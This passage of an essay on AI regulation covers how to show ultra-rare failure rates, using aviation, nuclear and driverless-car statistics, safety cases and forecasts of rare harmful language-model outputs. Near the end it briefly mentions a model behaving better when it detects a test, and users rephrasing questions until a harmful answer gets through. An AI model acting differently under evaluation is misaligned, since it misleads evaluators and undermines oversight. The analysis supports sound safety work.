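The objection that AI is too varied for fixed numbers is weak for IDx-DR, which gives one of two answers about one disease. Experts can check each answer against a better set of pictures. The objection is also weak for an emergency-call system, because every call ends up in one of a few classes. It is stronger for the Chinese standard, where one percentage covers everything a chatbot might write, although evaluators can still count failures across the 31 categories. The standard's weaknesses are that users don't choose the questions and that every failure counts the same.

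The objection that AI changes too quickly is stronger against clinical trials like IDx-DR's than against the Chinese standard. The IDx-DR trial took about seven months to enrol patients, and its result applies to one locked version of the software. A company that released a new model every month couldn't repeat such a trial each time. The Chinese standard requires a new internal assessment after every important update, but a provider can run a thousand questions in a day and pay people to judge the answers within a week or two.

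Correcting the Chinese error rate would only require lowering the number of permitted failures from 100 to 84, without extra testing for providers. But a service that fails 8% of the time would then pass a content check 70% of the time instead of 99%, so some acceptable services would need improvement or a larger sample. Getting better questions would be more expensive. An evaluator could audit a random sample of 1,000 real conversations for the same 31 risks. Because most conversations are harmless, the threshold would have to be far below 10%. A service that gave a dangerous answer in 1% of real conversations would have about ten failures in the sample and pass easily under the present rule, but at a million conversations a day, it would give dangerous answers in 10,000 of them.

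## Failures too rare to count before release

An audit of 1,000 real conversations can measure a failure that happens once in a hundred, but not one that happens once in a billion. For some systems, failures that rare still matter because a single one could crash an airliner or help someone make a biological weapon. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have argued for more than thirty years about what regulators should ask for when nobody can count the failures in advance.

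### Three billion hours

A zero-failure test can count hours instead of cases. If a system exactly at the limit fails at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%, which takes

t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

It takes about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one per billion hours. If one failure occurs during testing, the required time rises to 4.7 billion hours.

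Civil aviation applies this limit to failures that could destroy an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the limit for any one of them isn't too strict.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a tester would have to wait to see even one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years on average to produce the first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, and developers of such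 expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

Some systems are easier to test. If a system receives only one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected testing time at 1.3 years. A flight-control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. Language models fall in between, since a developer can put millions of questions to one overnight, but someone or something must then judge the answers.

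Revisiting the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. The main doubt then is whether the test equipment and the program that marks the results can be trusted. If that program misses one disastrous answer in a billion, it reports the same perfect score as if there had been none.

### Debugging records and duplicate programs

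Developers have looked for ways to reach such low rates with less testing. One way is to record how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its faults, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

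The faults that cause the most failures show up first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the program could then run without failing. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

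Another idea comes from hardware, where designers install several copies of a part in case one breaks. Three teams could each write a version of the same program, and the system would follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion.

But versions of a program don't fail independently. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. A tester could easily miss this. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would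 overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. A developer who has one language model check another's answers risks the same kind of overestimate, especially if both were trained on much the same text.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should believe after t hours without a failure. If the observer knew nothing about the system beforehand, their answer is

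P(no failure in the next x hours) = t / (t + x).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test.

Past projects are one possible source of evidence. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had any other reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which is encouraging but leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. The estimate also applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure this.

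Mathematical proof looks more promising, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings that may be inaccurate. Exact proofs for neural networks also become unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons, according to Levy and Perl.

Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim than any part of it alone, though Littlewood and Strigini think the gain is far too small to meet the strictest requirements. In 2011 they rejected a common reading of their work, that no system can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They said the limit depends on the evidence, the money available for testing and the system, which could be anything from a protection system with a few lines of code to a national air traffic control network.

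### How aviation reaches its target on paper

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets stricter limits for worse outcomes. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few people once in 10 million, and one that could kill many, usually with the loss of the aircraft, once in a billion.

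Engineers show that they meet the last figure by multiplying larger ones. The FAA gives the example of a backup that may have failed without anyone noticing. If the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken at any given time, and the part it protects fails once in a million hours, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours. Testers can measure both rates. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so designers must also keep the parts separate and look for events that could damage both.

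The guidance also prohibits any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate that failure to be. Meeting the numerical limits provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies, so engineering judgment is still needed.

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers have no measured failure rate to put into the multiplication. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance". The manufacturer checks that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that it has found and corrected errors. These checks are more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explained in a reply to Airbus that for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process,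 such as Level A. So nobody has measured the software in an airliner against a rate of one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini criticise this position because the rules require a very low failure probability, acknowledge that nobody can prove it, and then accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods don't produce results that deserve confidence. The industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate that way.

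The best argument for aviation's approach is its record. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's standard, DO-178. But this counts only failures in which software departed from its specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software was following its specification when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The record also took decades of flying to build up, so it is little evidence of how a new kind of software will perform before its first flight.

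The approach may not carry over to AI for a deeper reason. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good development practice is evidence that a program contains no faults at all, which is a different claim from it failing less than once in a billion hours. The first claim can be credible for a short, carefully checked program, but not for a large neural network, because such networks visibly make mistakes that no process of writing and checking requirements has removed.

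In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a machine-learning system works safely within a declared operational domain. That includes robustness testing, controls on data quality and representativeness, performance monitoring, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. That link matters most for very rare failures. If a network that reads runway markings fails once in 10,000 landings, the aircraft can still be safe, provided something else catches the error.

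British nuclear regulators had already drawn a similar conclusion by the early 1990s. Under their guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, no one could claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety equipment. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, a large but achievable number. Pressure to claim greater reliability has continued, however. The protection system of the Sizewell B power station needed a failure probability of one in 10 million, and by 2011 the design for a new British reactor required one in a billion.

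### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars offer the best chance to compare such predictions with experience, because companies have put them on the road and counted the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

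Even a car that kills half as often as human drivers would probably fail that test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To give it an 82% chance of passing, the regulator would have to allow 12 deaths in 1.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before a car goes on sale, and that some questions would take hundreds of billions of miles to settle.

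Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo is approaching the smaller figure. By the end of March 2026, its cars had covered more than 220 million miles without a human driver, including about 81 million in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta (Waymo, 2026).

The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

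| Kind of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 82% |

The first row amounts to 47 fewer crashes than Waymo would expect of human drivers over the same distance, so a 94% reduction means about 3 crashes instead of 50. If we treat the 50 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 82% to 99%, and chance can't explain a difference that large. Waymo also publishes 95% intervals for its crash rates, and its charts include a city only if Waymo has driven enough miles there for a statistical comparison, which is more than most AI developers do with their benchmark scores.

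The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would not meet the usual 5% standard. The serious-injury figures suggest that deaths have fallen too, but only if driverless cars don't have some unusual way of killing people that rarely causes lesser injuries.

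Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the figures provide little evidence about driving on snowy mountain passes. The company has updated its software as it expanded, so applying the record to the next version requires an argument that the update made nothing worse.

Researchers have since tried to include such arguments in the calculation. In a 2025 post to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who co-wrote one follow-up to the RAND report objects that nobody would put a car on the road knowing only its mileage. Developers take many precautions first, and the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Even with these precautions counted, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving depends heavily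 on confidence before it.

### What road regulators accept

Rules for driverless cars combine a comparison with human drivers and a safety argument from the manufacturer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The United Nations' draft global regulation on automated driving, prepared for adoption in 2026, would require the manufacturer to have a safety management system and present a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Authorities would check both through audits and tests, and the manufacturer would have to report on safety once the vehicle is in service.

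The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a number. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Proving the suggested figure by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. That is more than three times the distance in Waymo's analysis. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new vehicle therefore has to rely on simulation, track tests and argument, and can confirm the figure only after years of sales, if at all.

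### Safety cases

The structured argument that these rules require is called a safety case, and AI developers have begun to write them too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It has three elements. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model cannot help a novice break into a bank's network". The evidence might be the results of security experts' attempt to get such help. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the experts were better at getting such help than any novice would be.

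Writing the argument down gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, which a test score alone does not. In this example, the reviewer could ask how long the experts tried, or whether a novice given a month might do better than an expert given an afternoon.

But a safety case can also make weak evidence look orderly. Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with an AI system that counts as acceptable for deployment because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the organisation's limit is 0.25. They give no interval for the score and don't explain what it measures.

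Suppose the score is the share of test cases that went wrong. With 9 failures in 50 cases, the score would be 0.18, but the exact upper bound at an alpha of 5% would be 0.29, and the system would fail. With 36 failures in 200 cases, the bound would be 0.23, and it would pass. If the score instead combines experts' ratings of likelihood and severity, no binomial formula applies, and the uncertainty comes mainly from how much the experts disagree. A regulator who sees only a score of 0.18 and a threshold of 0.25 can't tell which of these situations applies. The paper does support the use of confidence limits elsewhere, and one of its other examples compares a system's error rate with that of humans "at 95% confidence".

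Another of its examples is the argument that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as earlier versions that people have used safely for over a year. This is reasonable for common failures but very weak evidence about disasters, because a year without one shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than three times a year on average. If developers justify each new version by comparing it with the one before, the safety case for the whole series may depend on a record too short to reveal rare disasters.

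The assumptions in a safety case usually limit its strength more than the calculations do. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to take account of this, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever an assumption is false:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption is false).

Suppose a developer calculates a one in a billion chance that its model will help with a biological weapon, assuming that a filter blocks every dangerous request and that nobody steals the model. If reviewers are 99% sure of those assumptions, they can conclude only that the chance is at most about 1%. This limit is pessimistic, since a stolen model might never reach anyone who wants a weapon, but the developer would have to argue separately for a lower one. Reducing the one in a billion figure would still leave the limit at about 1%.

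### Forecasting the worst answer

Researchers have also tried to predict behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of drawing out a harmful answer. This probability is tiny for nearly all questions, but testers can often estimate it, for example by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. The test then gives a probability for each question instead of a pass or fail.

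The method looks at the questions with the highest probabilities and asks how much worse the worst one gets as the number of questions grows. It converts each probability p into a score,

s = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that for many distributions the far end follows a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of questions that score above s falls in a straight line as s increases. The tester fits the line to the highest scores in the sample and extends it.

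Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. The worst has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing instructions for a nerve agent, and the tenth worst has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance. The worst question is ten times as rare as the tenth worst, and its exponent is a quarter smaller, 6 instead of 8. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions cuts the worst question's exponent by a quarter of its current value.

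| Questions asked | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

According to the forecast, one user in a group of a million will probably ask a question that gets a harmful answer about once in 340 attempts, and that user may try more than once. A developer who saw no harmful answer in the test might have thought the model safe. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemicals, for up to a thousand times as many questions as in the test.

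The forecast is sensitive to a few extreme results. If the worst question in the test had a chance of one in 10 million instead of one in a million, the same calculation would give 1 in 49,000 for a million users, more than 100 times lower. Fitting the line to more than two questions reduces this sensitivity, but a regulator should still ask for an interval around the forecast.

The extrapolation also depends on the test questions coming from the same mix as real ones. Someone determined to get a harmful answer will keep changing the question until one version works. The line may also bend somewhere beyond the test, for instance if a rare language or an odd format bypasses the model's training altogether. And if the model behaves better when it detects a test, all the estimated probabilities will be too low. Going from a thousand questions to a million is a much smaller step than going to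 the billions that a popular chatbot may receive, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight that far.

Even so, the method provides more information from a test than counting failures does. A developer who observes no failures in 1,000 questions gets the same upper bound on the failure rate whether or not the model came close to failing. The forecast can distinguish these cases, and a regulator could use it to reject a model or ask for more tests, which requires less precision than approving one.

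### What the rules for general-purpose models demand

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies that sign it must identify serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, and define in advance which levels of risk they will accept. They must then evaluate the model, estimate the risks and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also leave a safety margin for the limitations of their evaluations.

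The code doesn't set an acceptable rate of disaster or a confidence level, and a company may express its risk estimates as probabilities, as scores or in words. The safety margin serves partly the same purpose as an upper confidence bound, because both leave a gap between the measured result and the limit. But anyone can check a bound against the number of cases and failures, whereas the company has to judge how large a margin is enough. That judgment may be unavoidable for risks that no test can count, but tests can count how often a known type of attack succeeds against a model, and the AI Office could reasonably ask for those counts.

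OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a review before staff can use it and before release. The earlier review makes sense because a very capable model could do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. As announced, the policy centres on the safety argument and the review, so an outsider would still have to ask what failure rate each safety case supports and with what confidence.

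By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

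According to Transformer, the bills are mainly about who may inspect and block a model, and the new regulator would apparently choose the confidence level. That may be wise for disasters. If Congress required 95% confidence that a model would cause no more than one disaster per billion hours, no developer could comply, and the regulator would have to ban every advanced model or pretend that some had passed. The MONITOR Act would still force the regulator to decide how much evidence is enough, because someone has to sign each approval.

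### Refusing, trusting the argument or limiting use

Littlewood and Strigini think a regulator has only a few honest options when nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate: refuse the system, allow it while admitting limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They consider the last a political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

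Refusing approval is the safest choice only if people can do without the system. If driverless cars kill half as often as human drivers, about five more people die for every billion miles that people drive themselves while waiting for proof. A fire alarm that misses one fire in 10,000 is still worth installing in a building that has no alarm. The argument for refusal is much stronger where a failure could kill thousands and the benefits are modest or available in some other way. A regulator who refuses on these grounds should explain that no applicant could have passed, so that developers don't waste years on tests that can't succeed.

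Accepting an argued judgement lets useful systems through, but gives developers a reason to hire people who argue well. It also relies on experts whose confidence nobody can check against results, since the event has never happened. A regulator can make the judgement easier to examine by asking outside reviewers to put a probability on each main assumption. If one reviewer is 99% sure that the filter will hold and another only 80%, the regulator learns more from the disagreement than from an average. Littlewood and Strigini also regret that the industry has kept so little evidence on how well its methods work, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. AI regulators could start collecting such evidence now by recording which assumptions in approved safety cases later fail.

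The third option, limiting exposure, has worked well for driverless taxis. One crash kills few people, and for every death there are many less serious crashes that engineers can learn from. Companies could therefore start in a few cities, count injuries and airbag deployments, and expand as the evidence grew.

Gradual expansion protects people much less than it seems to against a disaster that gives no warning. Suppose a system has completed a million tasks safely and nobody knows anything else about it. By the formula for a clean record, the chance of a first disaster in the next 10,000 tasks is about 1%. But if the regulator keeps extending the limit until the total reaches 10 million tasks, the chance of a disaster along the way is 90%, however small the steps. That estimate is too high for a system with good safeguards, but the regulator has to get the extra confidence from the safeguards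 themselves, because the clean record will never be long enough to provide it.

Limiting what the system can do is therefore more useful here than limiting how many people use it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a claim that an AI system can't issue direct commands to industrial equipment. An inspector can check that claim by looking at how the plant connects its computers, without estimating how often the system would give a dangerous command. The protection then depends on a barrier simple enough to make the aviation argument about faultless design believable, and the AI itself only has to meet a failure rate that testers can measure.

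Barriers don't work for every danger. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the harm comes from its words, and a barrier has to understand those words to block them. The barrier will therefore probably be another AI model, which can also fail. Regulators can limit the chatbot to users whose identity the developer has checked, or require the developer to remove the dangerous knowledge, but neither measure guarantees a failure rate of one in a billion. If the remaining risk is still too high for the benefit, the regulator has to refuse approval, even if nobody has shown that the model is unsafe.
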